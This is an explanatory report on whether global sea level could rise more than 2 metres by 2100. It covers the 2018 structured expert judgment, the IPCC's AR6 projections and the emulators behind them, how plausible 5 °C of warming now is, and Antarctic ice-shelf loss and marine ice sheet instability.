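# Sea-level rise by 2100 and the expert estimate of a 5 percent chance of more than 2 metres

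## What the projections measure and where the water comes from

A widely reported estimate gives a 5 percent chance that global sea level will rise by more than 2 metres by 2100. The estimate applies only to a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. It comes from a 2018 exercise in which 22 ice-sheet specialists judged how likely different amounts of ice loss were.

The published estimates differ slightly from the reported 5 percent chance of more than 2 m. For a world 5 °C warmer, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) gives a 5 percent chance of a rise of more than 2.38 m. *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance of exceeding 2 m at about 10 percent for the same warming. To interpret either figure, a reader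 needs to know the baseline from which the rise is measured and how likely 5 °C of warming is.

Global mean sea level is the average height of the ocean surface. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, covers it in a chapter of its Sixth Assessment Report, *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change* (Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues, 2021). The chapter defines a change in global mean sea level as the change in the ocean's volume divided by the ocean's surface area. The volume grows when seawater warms and becomes less dense, and when water arrives from land. Salt also alters the density of seawater, which matters in particular regions but has a negligible effect on the global mean.

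Sea-level rise at any one coast differs from the global average because land sinks or rises, currents pile up water, and gravity draws the ocean towards ice sheets. When a body of ice loses mass, the sea falls relative to the land within about 2,000 km of it and rises by more than the global average beyond roughly 7,000 km. In their median projections, Fox-Kemper and colleagues still expect the rise at most coasts by 2100 to be within 20 percent of the global average. If most of the rise came from one ice sheet, the regional differences would follow that ice sheet's pattern more closely.

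### The stores of water

The oceans rose by about 20 cm from 1901 to 2018. Thermal expansion, the swelling of seawater as it warms, accounts for 38 percent of that rise, melting glaciers for 41 percent, and other sources for about a fifth. The mix has changed, with Greenland and Antarctica together contributing four times as much in 2010–2019 as in 1992–1999. Over 2006–2018, glaciers and ice sheets combined added more than thermal expansion did.

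Raising global sea level by one millimetre takes 362.5 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of water, because the ocean covers about 362.5 million square kilometres and a cubic kilometre of fresh water weighs a gigatonne. Greenland's loss of 4,890 gigatonnes between 1992 and 2020 therefore raised the sea by 13.5 mm.

Glaciers outside the two ice sheets could add only about 44 cm to sea level if they all melted, by the same conversion. Fox-Kemper and colleagues project that under very high emissions these glaciers will lose 58,000 gigatonnes between 2015 and 2100, or 36 percent of their mass, which implies a total of about 160,000 gigatonnes. Changes in the water stored on land in lakes, soils, aquifers and reservoirs matter less than glaciers do. New dams lower sea level by holding water back, while pumping groundwater raises it because the water mostly ends up in the sea.

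The remaining source is the ice sheets. Greenland's sea-level equivalent, the rise that would follow if its whole ice sheet melted, is 7.42 m, give or take 5 cm, according to *BedMachine v3* (Morlighem, Williams and colleagues, 2017). The study combined aircraft radar soundings of the ice with sonar maps of the fjords. Near the coast, where radar works badly, it calculated the ice's thickness from its speed and the conservation of mass between flight lines. Antarctica's sea-level equivalent is 58 m, according to *Bedmap3 updated ice bed, surface and thickness gridded datasets for Antarctica* (Pritchard, Fretwell and colleagues, 2025). *The Antarctic Ice Sheet and Sea Level* attributes 52 m to the East Antarctic ice sheet, 5.3 m to the West Antarctic, and the small remainder to the Antarctic Peninsula.

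A sea-level equivalent includes only the ice that would raise the ocean if it melted. Where an ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, seawater would fill the space the ice left, so only the ice above the height at which it would float adds to sea level. The correction is small in Greenland, where 2.93 of the 2.99 million cubic kilometres of ice count, but large in Antarctica. The 26.4 million cubic kilometres of grounded ice there contain enough water for about 67 m of sea-level rise but could add only 58 m, because almost 47 percent of the area under the ice lies below sea level. The instabilities that some glaciologists fear in Antarctica depend on the bed being below sea level.

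The Antarctic total is well established. Pritchard and colleagues drew on 277 surveys from sixty years, and their total is within a metre of those from the two earlier versions of the map. They had to interpolate the ice thickness in 93 percent of their 500-metre grid cells. This hardly affects the total, but it makes the detail less reliable, which matters a good deal when calculating how fast a particular glacier will retreat.

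The ice sheets hold more than enough ice to raise sea level by 2 m, which is equivalent to about 3 percent of their total. The difficulty is speed, because a rise of 2 m between 2000 and 2100 means an average of 20 mm a year, compared with 3.7 mm a year over 2006–2018.

### How an ice sheet gains and loses mass

In the scheme that the experts used in 2018, an ice sheet has one source of income and two kinds of expenditure. Accumulation is the snow that falls on it and stays. Surface runoff is meltwater that drains away to the sea. Discharge is ice that flows off the land into the ocean across the grounding line, the line where a glacier lifts off its bed and begins to float. The yearly change is then

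change in mass = accumulation − runoff − discharge

and glaciologists call the first two terms together (accumulation minus runoff) the surface mass balance. The sum ignores lesser items, such as ice that evaporates directly. It stops at the grounding line because floating ice already displaces its own weight of seawater, and so adds next to nothing to the sea when it melts.

An ice sheet can shed enormous amounts of ice without raising sea level, as long as snowfall replaces what it loses. For example, a hypothetical ice sheet that receives 2,000 gigatonnes of snow a year and loses 500 as runoff and 1,500 as discharge is in balance. If its glaciers speed up and discharge grows by a tenth, it has a net loss of 150 gigatonnes a year, which raises sea level by 0.4 mm a year. Projections estimate imbalances like this one, which are small differences between large flows.

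The atmosphere governs accumulation and runoff, which can vary widely from year to year. Discharge depends mostly on the ocean and on the slow mechanics of the ice. Greenland's discharge varied by around 6 percent between 1972 and 1999, while its surface mass balance varied from year to year by more than a factor of two. Discharge then rose by 18 percent in 2000–2005 and roughly levelled off. Surface melting kept increasing, and the surface share of Greenland's losses grew from 42 percent in 2000–2005 to 68 percent in 2009–2012. Only about half of the meltwater that formed on Greenland between 1960 and 2014 ran off. Most of the rest sank into the snow, where it refroze or collected.

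Antarctica is colder and has little runoff; the 2018 exercise treated runoff from East Antarctica as zero. The continent's effect on sea level depends mainly on snowfall and discharge. Many of its glaciers feed ice shelves, the floating extensions of the ice sheet. A shelf that presses against islands or the sides of a bay holds back the ice behind it, an effect called buttressing. Warm seawater has thinned the shelves of West Antarctica from below, and the glaciers behind them have sped up.

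More snow counteracts these losses and can make an ice sheet's contribution to sea level negative. Fox-Kemper and colleagues cite an estimate, in which the IPCC has medium confidence, that heavier snowfall on East Antarctica lowered sea level by 7.7 mm in the twentieth century, and heavier snowfall on West Antarctica lowered it by 2.8 mm. Bamber and colleagues use the same process to explain why, at the low end of their experts' range, the ice sheets contribute less than they do now.

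The terms also affect one another. More melting can reduce discharge, because ice that melts at the surface of Greenland can no longer flow into the sea, and a glacier that retreats onto dry land loses contact with the warm water that was melting its front. On an ice shelf, melting can instead increase discharge, since meltwater that drains into crevasses may split the shelf and release the glacier behind it. Anyone who estimates the three terms separately therefore has to decide how to combine them.

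### Reading the numbers

Sea-level projections use different baselines. Bamber and colleagues give total rise above the level in 2000. The IPCC measures its projections from the 1995–2014 average, but some of its charts start from 1900. To convert from the first baseline to the second, the IPCC (2024) adds 0.158 m, the rise observed between them. The 1995–2014 average is only about 1.5 cm above the 2000 level, because the sea was rising by roughly 3 mm a year then. A sea 2 m higher than in 2000 is therefore about 2.14 m higher than in 1900. Warming is usually measured from the average temperature of 1850–1900.

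In 2018 the experts estimated how far the ice sheets would depart from their average behaviour in 2000–2010, when they were already adding 0.76 mm a year to sea level. That rate would add 7.6 cm over a century. Bamber and colleagues quote ice-sheet figures both with and without this background contribution, and the two are easy to confuse.

Projections also depend on an emissions pathway, which is an assumed course of greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC's current pathways have names such as SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5, which Slangen, Palmer and colleagues (2022) explain in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*. The first digit identifies a scenario for society (1 for a turn to sustainability, 5 for growth on fossil fuels), and the last number is the strength of the human influence on the planet's energy balance in 2100, in watts per square metre. Older studies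 use the label RCP with the same kind of number, as in RCP8.5.

Each emissions pathway corresponds to a range of temperatures, because scientists are unsure how much warming a given quantity of emissions causes. According to the European Environment Agency's *Observed and projected change in global mean sea level*, the world in 2081–2100 would very likely be 1.3 to 2.4 °C warmer than in 1850–1900 under SSP1-2.6, 2.1 to 3.5 °C warmer under SSP2-4.5, and 3.3 to 5.7 °C warmer under SSP5-8.5.

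The 2018 exercise started from temperature instead, with one world that reaches 2 °C of warming in 2100 and another that reaches 5 °C. Bamber and colleagues chose this design to separate the experts' views on ice from their views on the climate's sensitivity to emissions. The spread of the experts' ice-sheet estimates therefore leaves out uncertainty about warming, which the spread for an emissions pathway includes. Although the hotter world reaches 5 °C in 2100, its warming averages 4.5 °C over 2081–2100, close to the median of 4.3 °C for RCP8.5, the IPCC's highest pathway.

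Most results are given as percentiles. A percentile is the value that the outcome stays below with the stated probability, so the 95th percentile has a 5 percent chance of proving too low. If the 95th percentile is 2.38 m, the popular estimate of a 5 percent chance of more than 2 m is in practice too low, because 5 percent is the chance of passing 2.38 m.

The 95th percentiles for separate ice sheets cannot be added to get the 95th percentile of their total unless the ice sheets always reach their extremes together. If three ice sheets behave independently and each has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its own 95th percentile, the chance that all three do so is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. A total above the sum of the three 95th percentiles would then be much less likely than 1 in 20.

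All of these probabilities carry an "if". Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that only two futures are possible: a hot one with a 5 percent chance of more than 2 m, and a cooler one with a chance of 0.5 percent. If the hot future itself has a 20 percent chance of coming about, the overall probability is

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 1.4%

If the chance of the hot future is halved, the overall chance of more than 2 m drops to just under 1 percent, even with the same expert estimates for the ice. These weights are invented. Nobody asked the experts in 2018 how probable 5 °C was, so their answers alone cannot give an overall chance of more than 2 m. The choice of weight therefore matters. The European Environment Agency notes that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 arise in economic models only under the fossil-fuelled storyline, while SSP2-4.5, with about 2.7 °C by the end of the century,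 roughly matches the upper end of what governments had pledged for 2030.

The IPCC grades its findings on two separate scales, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. Confidence is a qualitative judgment of how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. A likely range usually runs from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, which leaves up to a third of the probability outside it and doesn't show how far sea level could rise above the top of the range. Slangen and colleagues show that the meaning of "likely range" has also changed between reports. In 2013 the IPCC took the range that held 90 percent of model results and called it only likely, to allow for errors that the models share. In 2021 it compared several probability distributions and used the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile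 among them.

The IPCC publishes two sets of sea-level projections, one with medium confidence and one with low confidence. The medium-confidence set leaves out ice-sheet processes that scientists understand poorly. The low-confidence set, which exists only for SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5, includes them, partly by using the 2018 experts' answers. It also gives 17th and 83rd percentiles, but the IPCC does not call the range between them likely because there is too little evidence and too much disagreement.

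## What climate and ice-sheet models project for each emissions pathway

In the IPCC's medium-confidence projections, the central estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 ranges from 0.38 m under very low emissions to 0.77 m under very high emissions, far below 2 m. Model results are fairly consistent for how seawater and glaciers respond to warming, but they vary much more for Antarctica, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the total.

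### From emissions to sea level

Researchers first turn a storyline about population, economic growth, technology and climate policy into yearly emissions of each greenhouse gas. A climate model then converts the emissions into warming. Full climate models simulate the atmosphere and ocean on a three-dimensional grid and are slow to run, so the IPCC relied in 2021 on a much simpler model with two layers, as Slangen and colleagues explain. The upper layer stands for the air, the land and the surface ocean, and the lower one for the deep ocean. In its basic form the model has two equations:

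C dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − D)

K dD/dt = γ(T − D)

T and D are the warming of the upper and lower layers, and C and K are their heat capacities. F is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, λT is the extra heat that a warmer surface radiates to space, and γ(T − D) is the heat that passes into the deep ocean. If F levels off, the surface soon warms more slowly, but heat keeps flowing downward as long as the deep ocean has warmed less than the surface. This is one reason the sea keeps rising long after surface temperatures stabilize.

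The newest full climate models have a higher average climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) than the IPCC's assessment of about 3 °C. The IPCC also used the simple two-layer model to correct for this bias, by fitting it to that assessment and to observations, including past warming and the heat the ocean has already absorbed. This choice made less difference to sea level than to temperature. Slangen and colleagues describe a test in which Hermans and colleagues fed the newer models' output into the IPCC's 2013 method. Median warming under an intermediate pathway rose from 1.9 to 2.5 °C, but the top of the likely range for sea level in 2100 rose by only 3 to 7 cm across all pathways.

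Thermal expansion follows almost directly from the heat the ocean absorbs. According to the corrected figures in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021), the ocean gained 0.396 yottajoules of heat (a yottajoule is 10²⁴ joules) between 1971 and 2018, and thermal expansion raised sea level by 47.5 mm, or about 12 cm per yottajoule. At that rate, the 30 cm of expansion that the IPCC projects by 2100 under very high emissions would take about 2.5 yottajoules, roughly six times the 1971–2018 gain.

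Land ice is harder to project, because detailed ice-sheet models are too slow to run for every combination of warming and model settings. The IPCC instead used emulators, which are fast statistical approximations fitted to a limited number of runs of the slower models. Those runs came from coordinated projects in which many research groups simulated the same cases: ISMIP6 for both ice sheets, LARMIP-2 for Antarctica alone, and GlacierMIP2 for glaciers.

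The IPCC used a Gaussian process emulator for the ISMIP6 ice-sheet simulations and the glaciers. The emulator treats the ice loss in a simulation as a smooth function of inputs such as global temperature and the sensitivity of the ice to warm seawater. It interpolates between the inputs that modellers have tried, and its error bars widen with distance from them.

The LARMIP-2 emulator works differently. Suppose that a short pulse of extra melting under an ice shelf leads, after some number of years, to a sea-level contribution R. If each year's melting acts independently of the rest, the total contribution S by year t is the sum of all the delayed responses:

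S(t) = ∫ M(τ) R(t − τ) dτ

where M(τ) is the extra melting in year τ. The formula implies that twice the melting causes twice the loss, which could fail if a retreat became self-sustaining. It also covers only discharge, so the IPCC added a separate formula for snowfall and surface melting.

The last component is water stored on land, which the IPCC projected based on the population assumed in each pathway. A computer then draws one possible course of warming, draws a value for each of the five components from the distribution that fits this warming, and adds them up. It repeats this many times, and the IPCC takes percentiles from the resulting distribution of totals. When the computer draws a warmer course, thermal expansion, glacier loss and Greenland's loss all tend to be higher. Apart from this shared dependence on temperature, the method treats the components as independent, so an unusually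 large loss from Greenland does not make a large loss from Antarctica more likely. The IPCC made the calculation with each of the two Antarctic methods and set the likely range to cover both results.

Emulators let the IPCC do three things that the slow models could not: match the ice projections to its own assessment of climate sensitivity, cover all five pathways although most of the ice simulations had used the older RCP ones, and explore the uncertainties with far more samples. But the simpler model's assumptions may bias the results. The Gaussian process emulator, for example, does not represent how one year's loss relates to the next, so the IPCC had to use cruder emulators to estimate rates of rise. It also handles each glacier region separately, which may make the glacier range slightly too narrow. Emulators also omit any process missing from the underlying ice-sheet models.

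### The projections for 2050, 2100 and 2150

The table gives the IPCC's medium-confidence projections in metres above the 1995–2014 average, with likely ranges in brackets. The last column is the median rate of rise in 2080–2100.

| Pathway | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | Rate, mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 (very low) | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) | 0.38 (0.28–0.55) | 0.57 (0.37–0.86) | 4.2 |
| SSP1-2.6 (low) | 0.19 (0.16–0.25) | 0.44 (0.32–0.62) | 0.68 (0.46–0.99) | 5.2 |
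| SSP2-4.5 (intermediate) | 0.20 (0.17–0.26) | 0.56 (0.44–0.76) | 0.92 (0.66–1.33) | 7.7 |
| SSP3-7.0 (high) | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) | 0.68 (0.55–0.90) | 1.19 (0.89–1.65) | 10.4 |
| SSP5-8.5 (very high) | 0.23 (0.20–0.29) | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) | 1.32 (0.98–1.88) | 12.1 |

Under the highest pathway, the top of the likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 is about 1 m. The likely range for the rate in 2080–2100 reaches 17.6 mm a year, still below the average of 20 mm a year needed for a 2 m rise. These projections do not give the probability of a 2 m rise, but they mean it would require ice to behave in ways that these models rarely or never produce.

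Some components of sea-level rise depend much more on emissions than others. The next table compares a low pathway with a very high one in 2100, again in metres with likely ranges.

| Component | SSP1-2.6 | SSP5-8.5 | Difference in medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | 0.14 (0.11–0.18) | 0.30 (0.24–0.36) | 0.16 |
| Glaciers | 0.09 (0.07–0.11) | 0.18 (0.15–0.20) | 0.09 |
| Greenland | 0.06 (0.01–0.10) | 0.13 (0.09–0.18) | 0.07 |
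| Antarctica | 0.11 (0.03–0.27) | 0.12 (0.03–0.34) | 0.01 |
| Water stored on land | 0.03 (0.01–0.04) | 0.03 (0.01–0.04) | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.44 (0.32–0.62) | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) | 0.33 |

Thermal expansion accounts for about half of the difference between the pathways, and glaciers and Greenland for nearly all the rest. Antarctica's median contribution hardly changes between pathways, because heavier snowfall in a warmer world offsets much of the extra ice discharge. Yet its range is by far the widest, because the models simulate the other components well but barely constrain Antarctica's response to emissions. Under SSP5-8.5, Antarctica's likely range spans 31 cm, compared with 12 cm for thermal expansion, 9 cm for Greenland and 5 cm for glaciers.

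Under SSP5-8.5, the medians of the five contributions to sea-level rise sum to 0.76 m, almost equal to the median of the total. Their upper ends sum to 1.12 m, while the upper end of the total is 1.01 m, because the IPCC's method seldom draws high values for all five at once. If ice losses from Greenland and Antarctica tended to be extreme at the same time for reasons other than temperature, the true upper end of the total would be higher.

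The IPCC also sorted its projections by warming, so they can be compared directly with the experts' estimates for 5 °C. The median rise by 2100 is 0.51 m (likely range 0.40–0.69) for 2 °C of warming, 0.61 m (0.50–0.81) for 3 °C, 0.70 m (0.58–0.92) for 4 °C and 0.81 m (0.69–1.05) for 5 °C. Each extra degree adds about 10 cm to the median. The experts' 95th percentile for 5 °C is 2.38 m, which is 1.33 m above the top of the IPCC's likely range, its 83rd percentile. The difference in percentiles alone cannot explain such a wide gap, so the experts must have allowed for ice losses that the medium-confidence models leave out.

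### Why the pathways separate late

The median projections for the lowest and highest emissions pathways differ by 5 cm in 2050, which is less than the width of either likely range, and by 39 cm in 2100. The gap is small at first because temperatures under the different pathways take time to diverge, and sea level lags behind warming. The IPCC expects the amount of deep-ocean warming to depend on the pathway only after about 2040.

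A rough estimate of the delay assumes that the rate of sea-level rise is proportional to warming, and that the difference in warming between two pathways grows steadily from zero in 2020. The difference in sea level is then proportional to the accumulated difference in warming, which grows with the square of time. By 2050, after 30 of the 80 years to 2100, it should have reached (30/80)², or 14 percent, of its value in 2100. In the IPCC's projections, the medians for SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5 differ by 4 cm in 2050 and 33 cm in 2100, a ratio of 12 percent. This is close enough to the estimate to suggest that accumulation explains most of the delay.

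The gap between emissions pathways keeps widening after 2100. In 2080–2100 the sea rises about 7 mm a year faster under SSP5-8.5 than under SSP1-2.6. If that difference persisted, it would add 35 cm to the gap by 2150, when the IPCC's medians differ by 64 cm in total. The IPCC estimates that the sea would rise by 2 to 6 m over 2,000 years if warming peaked at 2 °C, and by 19 to 22 m if it peaked at 5 °C. It also has high confidence that the rise will eventually pass 1.01 m, the top of the likely range for SSP5-8.5 in 2100, under every future warming scenario, though emissions will mainly determine how many centuries that takes.

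The choice of emissions pathway matters little to someone planning a sea wall to last until 2050. It matters more to whether sea level rises 2 m by 2100, but the median projections for that year still differ from each other by much less than any of them falls short of 2 m.

### How the central estimates have changed

The IPCC published projections in 2013, in a 2019 special report on the ocean and frozen regions, and in 2021. Converted to the same baseline, the totals for 2100 in metres are:

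| Report | Low emissions | Very high emissions | Antarctica's part, very high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.41 (0.25–0.58) | 0.71 (0.49–0.95) | 0.04 (−0.08–0.14) |
| 2019 | 0.40 (0.26–0.56) | 0.81 (0.58–1.07) | 0.12 (0.03–0.28) |
| 2021 | 0.44 (0.32–0.62) | 0.77 (0.63–1.01) | 0.12 (0.03–0.34) |

Almost all of the change in the projections between 2013 and 2021 came from Antarctica. For very high emissions, the medians of the other four components sum to 0.67 m in 2013 and 0.64 m in 2021, while Antarctica's median tripled. In 2013 the IPCC judged that there was too little evidence to link Antarctic ice flow to emissions, so it used the same ice-flow estimate for every pathway. In 2019 it instead used five modelling studies whose results varied with emissions, which raised the total for the high pathway and slightly lowered it for the low one. Slangen and colleagues note that two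 of those studies left out the increase in snowfall, which may have exaggerated the effect of emissions. The 2021 emulators included snowfall, and the difference between low and very high emissions shrank from 41 cm to 33 cm.

Between 2013 and 2021, the IPCC's projected ranges narrowed for glaciers and, under very high emissions, for Greenland. This was partly because the models improved and partly because the IPCC used a narrower range of warming as input. For the highest pathway, the width of that warming range fell from about 2.8 °C to 1.9 °C. Antarctica's range widened, partly because it now covered two methods that gave different results.

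Projections agree more closely on the median than on the upper end. More than four-fifths of the median for SSP5-8.5 comes from components for which the models give similar results, and a moderate Antarctic contribution changes it by only a few centimetres. The upper end depends on how fast Antarctic ice could flow into the sea if conditions turned out badly. Slangen and colleagues describe this as deep uncertainty, meaning that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, which models or probability distributions to use. Including one more mechanism of collapse may greatly raise a projection's 95th percentile while barely changing its median. For SSP5-8.5, for example, the IPCC's low-confidence set raises the median by 11 cm and the 83rd percentile by 59 cm.

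In 2013 the IPCC assessed this risk qualitatively. It wrote that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level could raise the sea substantially above the likely range this century, and it had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre. Observations since 2007 have stayed close to the 2013 projections, but a decade or so of agreement is little guide to a collapse that has yet to start. Similarly, stable median projections are good evidence about the most probable outcome but don't do much to establish the chance of 2 m.

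### Whether the low-emissions projections are too low

Millman and colleagues argue that projections for SSP1-1.9 and SSP1-2.6 may understate how fast and how far the sea will rise. They cite recent ice-sheet observations, the limits of the models, the trend in emissions and the shortfall in governments' commitments. If the world stays on SSP3-7.0, which they consider its current path, they recommend planning for more than 1 m of rise by 2100 and call more than 2 m a real possibility.

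The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that the world will emit more than the low pathways assume, which seems right. Emissions have not begun the rapid fall that SSP1-1.9 assumed from 2020, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that even the lowest path that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) considers still open would take warming to a peak of about 1.7 to 1.8 °C. This is a reason to choose a different pathway, but it does not affect the projection of what would happen if emissions fell as fast as SSP1-2.6 assumes.

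The other claim is that ice would respond more strongly than the models project, even with low emissions. Greenland's recent ice loss supports this, at least for the bottom of the range. Greenland raised the sea by 0.63 mm a year in 2006–2018, and at that rate it would add about 6 cm by 2100. That equals the IPCC's median for SSP1-2.6, whose likely range goes down to 1 cm. The lower half of the range therefore requires Greenland to lose ice more slowly than it did in those years, in a warmer climate. This could happen, since those years may have included unusually warm summers, but it is hard to justify as the default assumption. The Greenland calculation does not support the claim about 2 m, which depends on Antarctic processes.

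The choice of SSP3-7.0 as today's path also looks too pessimistic, because that pathway leads to about 3.7 °C of warming by 2100, roughly a degree more than current estimates under existing policies.

### How plausible 5 °C by 2100 now is

The latest estimates of warming under current policies are similar. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7 °C by 2100, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. Its estimate falls to 2.6 °C if governments meet all their targets for 2030 and 2035, and to 1.9 °C if they also keep every longer-term promise. UNEP's estimate for current policies was 2.8 °C in its 2025 report, down from 3.1 °C a year earlier, according to the summary in University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). It was again 2.8 °C in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

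Policies can weaken, so judging whether the world could warm by 5 °C requires an estimate of how high emissions could plausibly go. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven emissions scenarios that the next generation of climate models and the IPCC's next assessment will use. They judge that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. In their new High scenario, governments roll back existing policies and the expansion of renewable energy slows substantially.

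Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through 841 versions of the same simple climate model to represent uncertainty about the climate. Emissions in the new High scenario total about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, half as much as in the old SSP5-8.5. Median warming in 2100 is 3.3 °C in the High scenario (5–95 percent range 2.6 to 4.4 °C), 2.9 °C (2.2 to 3.9 °C) in the Medium scenario, in which the policies of 2025 continue, and about 4.6 °C (3.5 to 6.2 °C) in SSP5-8.5.

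Hausfather attributes around 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C difference in projected warming between SSP5-8.5 and current policies to real reductions in expected emissions. The rest arises because SSP5-8.5 was a worst case from the start, although many readers mistook it for a forecast.

These ranges allow a rough estimate of the chance of exceeding 5 °C in 2100. A lognormal curve (a bell curve with a longer upper tail) drawn through each scenario's median and 95th percentile gives about 1 percent for High and about 0.1 percent for Medium. As a check, the same method gives nearly 4 percent for the chance of exceeding 4 °C under Medium, compared with around 3 percent in Hausfather's model runs. Even under SSP5-8.5, the chance of exceeding 5 °C comes out at only about one in three.

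These numbers may be somewhat too low. Hausfather's simple model runs 0.1 to 0.3 °C cooler at the high end than the IPCC's assessment, and correcting for this would raise the estimate for the High scenario to between 1 and 2 percent. Results from the full climate models are not yet available to show how much extra carbon dioxide might stay in the air as soils and oceans warm. Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, describe plausibility as a subjective judgment, and accept that the future may fall outside their range. But even giving emissions like those of SSP5-8.5 a 5 percent chance would add less than 2 percentage points to the overall probability of 5 °C of warming.

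The probability of 5 °C of warming by 2100 is therefore perhaps 1 or 2 percent on present evidence, and probably lower if current policies stay in place. It rises after 2100 because warming continues under the High scenario, passing 5 °C by 2150 in roughly 20 percent of Hausfather's runs.

Limiting warming reduces sea-level rise by 2100 proportionally less than it reduces temperature. The IPCC's median projection of sea-level rise for 2100 is 20 cm lower at 3 °C of warming, slightly above where current policies lead, than at 5 °C. The upper end of the likely range for Antarctica's contribution is 29 cm under the intermediate pathway and 34 cm under the highest.

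## How Antarctica could lose ice quickly, and what simulations of it show

Antarctica would have to add about 1.36 m for the global total to reach 2 m by 2100 under very high emissions (SSP5-8.5). That is four times the top of the IPCC's likely range for Antarctica. The IPCC's medians for the other four components sum to 0.64 m in this scenario. If all four reached the tops of their likely ranges, they would sum to 0.78 m, and Antarctica would still have to add 1.22 m. Under low emissions (SSP1-2.6), the other medians sum to 0.32 m, and Antarctica would have to add 1.68 m.

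A contribution of 1.36 m is equivalent to about a quarter of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Spread evenly over the 75 years to 2100, it comes to 18 mm a year. West Antarctica's contribution grew from 0.15 mm a year in 1992 to 0.44 mm a year in 2017, according to *Stabilizing the West Antarctic Ice Sheet by surface mass deposition*, so the average for the rest of the century would have to be about forty times the 2017 rate. Most of that ice would have to leave as discharge, which seems unlikely to grow that much unless the retreat of the ice sustains itself. Glaciologists have proposed two ways this could happen, both of which begin with the loss of ice shelves.

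### From warm water to faster glaciers

The Amundsen Sea coast of West Antarctica accounts for about a third of the continent's ice loss, and its two best-known glaciers are Pine Island and Thwaites. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, Pine Island's yearly loss grew from 6 to more than 40 gigatonnes, and Thwaites's grew from about 30 to 52 gigatonnes.

The cause is deep ocean water that reaches the undersides of the ice shelves. At a depth of 700 m the water is 1.0 to 1.2 °C, which is warm enough to melt the ice because ice in contact with salt water at that depth melts at about −2.4 °C. Poinelli, Rignot and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Sea-level contribution from Thwaites Glacier doubles in an observation-constrained ice-sheet model* that the water melts 90 to 120 m of ice a year at the grounding line of Thwaites's main trunk.

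Melting weakens the buttressing, because a thinner shelf has less contact with the sides of its bay and with any rise in the seabed. The glacier behind then flows faster, stretches and thins until part of its front floats off the bed, which moves the grounding line inland. Sea level rises because more ice crosses the grounding line.

Meltwater can also destroy a shelf from above. The pressure of the surrounding ice normally squeezes a dry crevasse shut at some depth. Water is about 9 percent denser than ice, so the water in a full crevasse pushes outward harder than the ice pushes in, and the crack can run through the shelf to the sea. Glaciologists call this hydrofracture. The Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula collapsed suddenly in 2002 after meltwater covered it. DeConto, Pollard and colleagues (2021) report in *The Paris Climate Agreement and future sea level rise from Antarctica*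 that Crane Glacier, which the shelf had been holding back, sped up threefold and formed a cliff about 100 m tall.

The air over Antarctica's largest ice shelves is still too cold for meltwater to break them up by hydrofracture. Meltwater also has to fill the pores in the firn, the layer of old snow above the solid ice, before much of it can collect in crevasses. DeConto and Pollard (2016), in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, assumed that hydrofracture begins only where rain and meltwater runoff together exceed 1.5 m a year. Even so, warmer air caused most of the long-term ice loss in their simulations of intermediate and high emissions. When they warmed only the ocean, by more than 3 °C in the seas off West Antarctica, the ice sheet there took several thousand years to retreat.

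### Marine ice sheet instability

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on a bed that lies below sea level and gets deeper inland. On such a bed, the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, can undergo a self-sustaining retreat called marine ice sheet instability. As the line retreats onto deeper bed, the ice there is thicker, and thicker ice flows out much faster than thin ice, which causes further retreat.

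Schoof (2007), in *Ice sheet grounding line dynamics*, worked out how much faster. For a wide glacier that slides over its bed, the flux q (the volume of ice that crosses each metre of grounding line in a year) depends on the ice thickness h there as

q ∝ θ^(n/(m+1)) × h^((m+n+3)/(m+1))

Here n describes how readily ice deforms under stress, m describes how drag at the bed grows with sliding speed, and θ is the stretching stress at the grounding line as a fraction of what it would be without buttressing. With the standard values n = 3 and m = 1/3, the exponent on thickness is (19/3) ÷ (4/3) = 4.75. If the ice at the grounding line is 10 percent thicker, the flux is 1.1^4.75 = 1.57 times as large, because the ice also moves 43 percent faster.

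A glacier is in balance when snowfall upstream replaces the ice that flows out. If its grounding line then retreats a few kilometres, the snowfall supply hardly changes, but the outflow changes with the depth of the bed. If the bed rises inland, the ice at the new grounding line is thinner, so less flows out and the glacier recovers. If the bed deepens inland, the ice there is thicker, so more flows out. The glacier then thins and more of it floats, so the grounding line retreats again.

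Thwaites now ends in water about 600 m deep. The thickness of ice about to float is proportional to the water's depth, so under Schoof's formula, moving the grounding line to a bed 1,000 m deep would multiply the flux by (1000/600)^4.75, or about eleven, if there were no buttressing in either position. The formula describes glaciers close to a steady state, so it predicts the direction of a retreat better than how many decades it will take.

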